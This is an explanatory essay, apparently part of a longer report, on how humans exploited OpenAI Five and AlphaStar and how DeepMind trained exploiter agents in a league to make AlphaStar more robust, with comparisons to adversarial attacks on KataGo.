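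On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The blogger Irpan (2019) points out that one ranking had OG eleventh at the time, but he doesn't think this matters much. OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private. These eight straight wins are strong evidence that it played at least as well as top professionals, but they are compatible with a true win rate as low as about 69%.

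### The Arena

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April to find out whether creative opponents could beat it reliably. Before the event, Irpan predicted that someone would find a cheese strategy, players' slang for an unorthodox trick that wins easily.

In this event, called the Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team abandoned the game. Most of these teams were probably losing, but some left because of technical problems or because they disliked the choice of heroes. Of the 4,117 games that teams finished, OpenAI Five won 4,075 (99.0%).

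The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes, and mentions allegations that the human side had cheated.

One team won ten games, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports. The other 28 successful teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. (Engadget adds that three other teams won three games in a row, but Berner and colleagues' totals leave room for only two.)

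### How one team won ten in a row

According to ONE Esports, the players in the ten wins consistently avoided team fights and attacked different lanes, a strategy called split-pushing. They also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the human base. This made the base much harder to destroy, because Dota 2 greatly strengthens a team's buildings when no enemy creeps are nearby.

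The players used invisibility to attack buildings and then escape. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings and, once the Ancient was exposed, destroyed it quickly because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

None of these tactics is strange by human standards. OpenAI Five may have handled them badly because it tended to fight in large groups, as did the copies it trained against. Berner and colleagues write that early versions fell far behind when the enemy avoided fights at the start of the game. Later versions learned to gather resources when behind, but perhaps still met few opponents that avoided fights for a whole game. This resembles the explanation for KataGo's misjudged rings, in which both copies avoid the same kind of position, but nobody seems to have tested the idea for OpenAI Five.

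The hand-written code may also have contributed. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't fix, but he thought OpenAI Five could learn to deal with invisibility. The two problems may overlap, because Dota players often need to buy special items to see invisible heroes, and OpenAI Five's purchases followed a script.

During OpenAI Arena, players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord for beating OpenAI Five. The bots didn't learn from their Arena games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a working method could repeat it.

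The overall win rate of 99.4% is an average over opponents, so it is weak evidence about exploitability. If we treat the ten straight wins as a fair sample, that team's true win rate was probably at least 74%. The value of the game is one half when the sides are equally strong, so OpenAI Five's exploitability would be at least 0.24. This bound is too high, because we know about the team only through its streak, and it may have lost games before finding its method. But a team with the average human win rate of 0.6% would have essentially no chance of winning ten in a row.

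OpenAI later trained a new agent, called Rerun, entirely on the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and won more than 98% of their games. This raises the lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability to about 0.48, but it isn't evidence of a blind spot, because Rerun may simply have been better at Dota. The ten wins by one team are more informative because that team used a particular plan. But there is no record of how the team did against ordinary human opponents, so we can't tell whether there was a loop like the one in Go.

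### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In December 2018, DeepMind privately tested AlphaStar against two professional StarCraft II players. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0, but he was playing Protoss, which was not his usual race. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), a Protoss specialist and one of the strongest players in the world, by the same score.

These matches gave the humans little chance to study their opponent. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), AlphaStar was a league of agents with different strategies, and DeepMind drew agents from it without replacement. A weakness that a player noticed in one game might therefore be absent from the next agent.

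MaNa played a live game against a new version of AlphaStar on 24 January 2019. He used a flying transport to drop a few strong units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army turned back to deal with them, but MaNa lifted them out before it could. When the army set off again, he returned, and it turned back again. A human player would normally have left a few units at home and attacked with the rest.

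The repeated raids gave MaNa time to build an army of Immortals, heavy units effective against the Stalkers that made up most of AlphaStar's forces. He then won the game. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* describes his method as exploiting AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

The version of AlphaStar that lost was at a disadvantage because it had to move a camera around the map, as a human does, and could act only within the area on screen. The December versions could see their own units and all visible enemy units across the whole map at once. The losing version had also trained for only seven days.

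The camera may have contributed to AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. DeepMind argued that it made little difference, because the new version was rated almost as highly as one without a camera. But that rating came from DeepMind's internal leaderboard, where few opponents may have used raids like MaNa's. In a later test of agents trained only to imitate humans, those without a camera won 96% of games against StarCraft's built-in Elite bot, compared with 87% for those with one.

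One game isn't enough to separate the effects of the camera, the short training and the blind spot, or to show that MaNa would have won again. But AlphaStar repeated the same mistake several times in the game, so MaNa's win wasn't the result of a single lucky moment.

### Training exploiters inside a league

DeepMind trained its next version against agents meant to find its weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents. Each started by imitating human games, because random exploration would almost never discover a useful strategy that takes thousands of actions to carry out.

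The league had three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | itself, other main agents and past players | to beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | mainly the current main agents | to find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | all past players | to find flaws shared by the whole league |

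The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents, which then served as opponents. It produced almost 900 of these players in 44 days.

A main exploiter trained until it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or until it reached a time limit. The league then saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point, a model trained to imitate humans, so that it would find a new way to beat them. League exploiters followed a similar rule but had only a 25% chance of being reset, and main agents were never reset.

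Main exploiters resemble the adversaries trained against KataGo, except that their targets keep learning. They also start with a reasonable knowledge of the game instead of random weights. All twelve agents used the same number of chips, so three quarters of the league's learning hardware went to exploiters, a much larger commitment than in KataGo's adversarial training. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes exploiters that need less data, which would reduce the compute needed for this kind of league.

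### How the league chooses opponents

Ordinary fictitious self-play picks an agent's opponents from all earlier versions with equal probability. As these versions accumulate, the agent wastes more of its games on opponents it already beats and rarely meets the few that can exploit it. Similarly, KataGo rarely encountered ring-shaped groups of stones in self-play.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore prioritise difficult opponents. If *x*<sub>B</sub> is the learner's chance of beating opponent B, the probability of playing B is

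*f*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) / Σ over all opponents C of *f*(*x*<sub>C</sub>).

The usual choice is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and main agents that are struggling use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. This table shows how each rule would divide games among three opponents, with *p* set to 2 for illustration:

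| Chance of beating the opponent | Even choice | Hardest first | Similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 15% | 45% |
| 30% | 33% | 84% | 45% |

Main agents played 35% of their games by self-play and 50% against the league's past players, facing the harder ones more often. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.

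### What the exploiters added

The researchers tested parts of this design in smaller experiments, with Protoss playing Protoss on a single map. In one, they added each kind of exploiter in turn:

| League | Main agents' Elo | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters added too | 1,824 | 62% |

The population score measures how well one league does against another when each side plays its best mixture of agents. Vinyals and colleagues treat it as a measure of exploitability. However, a league's mixture can include its exploiters, so part of the increase in score may come from better attackers rather than main agents that are harder to exploit. The rise in the main agents' own Elo ratings is clearer evidence that practising against exploiters made them better players.

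Another experiment, run without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
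| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play and the half-and-half method produced agents only 21 Elo points apart. But the self-play agent typically had a past version that it beat less than half the time, while the other agent won at least 71% of games against each of its past versions. Elo ratings alone would not have shown most of this difference, as can also happen in Go.

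Main exploiters became less successful over the full training run. The main agents also got better at beating a separate set of agents that used particular human strategies, such as early attacks with flying units. Vinyals and colleagues take both results as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

The separate agents probably provide the better evidence, since the main agents hadn't trained against them. The exploiters' declining results might only mean they ran out of time before finding a harder exploit. In Go, too, a few weak adversaries made their victims look safer than they were.

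The exploiters, which were trained to find one opponent's flaws, were evidently easy for other players to beat, as the cyclic adversary is in Go. The researchers counted rock-paper-scissors loops in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million loops included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

### AlphaStar on the public ladder

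The final AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the official StarCraft II server, in 2019. It used a camera and had stricter limits on how often it could act than the December version. It could also play all three races on several maps, not just Protoss on one.

| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, at the level of Grandmaster, the game's highest league. But the server had about 90,000 ranked players, so as many as 180 may have been better. TLO's rating was about 6,336, higher than AlphaStar's with any race.

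AlphaStar lost 29 of these 90 games, but strong players may have won through ordinary good play rather than by finding exploits. Its opponents couldn't practise against it because they didn't know which account it was using. After players recognised an earlier version, DeepMind used several accounts in the final test to make AlphaStar harder to identify. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

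The professionals who knew AlphaStar best thought it still had weaknesses. TLO, who had joined the project, said that it "doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when he attacked in several places. This suggests that MaNa's January approach of dividing the AI's attention might still have worked to some extent. But TLO may have been describing a normal human limitation, since he thought the camera made AlphaStar's play fairer and more human. MaNa told DeepMind that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses", but didn't say what they were.

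### How far the comparison with Go goes

These cases show that exploits in strong game-playing AIs aren't confined to Go or to engines that use tree search. Visitors beat the 2017 bot with tricks it had never seen, one team won ten straight games against OpenAI Five, and MaNa got AlphaStar to make the same mistake repeatedly. But these AIs were nearer to human level than KataGo is, so a top professional who found a modest weakness in one may have been able to win most of their games, while the same weakness in KataGo might only reduce its winning margin.

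People also had different amounts of time to find exploits. In the Arena, teams played an average of just over two games each, far fewer than an adversary plays in training. One team still found a way to beat OpenAI Five repeatedly within four days, whereas years of human play against KataGo hadn't revealed the cyclic attack. OpenAI Five's weaknesses may have been easier to find, or its opponents may have been closer to it in strength, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

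OpenAI Five gives some evidence that game-playing AIs can stay exploitable as they scale. With eight times as much training compute, it went from losing to professionals to beating the world champions. The stronger version won 99.9% of games against its predecessor, but a human team could still use a strategy to beat it ten times in a row.

This doesn't show whether the extra training made OpenAI Five harder to exploit. The 2018 version never played in an Arena, and OpenAI changed the game's rules and available heroes in the meantime. People also didn't get a similar chance to look for weaknesses in Rerun, the stronger agent that followed.

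AlphaStar's experiments are better evidence about the choice of training opponents than about scale. They suggest that training against exploiters helps, but nobody froze the final AlphaStar and trained a new adversary against it for as long as the KataGo adversaries were trained. Its success on the ladder therefore doesn't show whether the league removed all its exploits or only those that its own exploiters had time to find.
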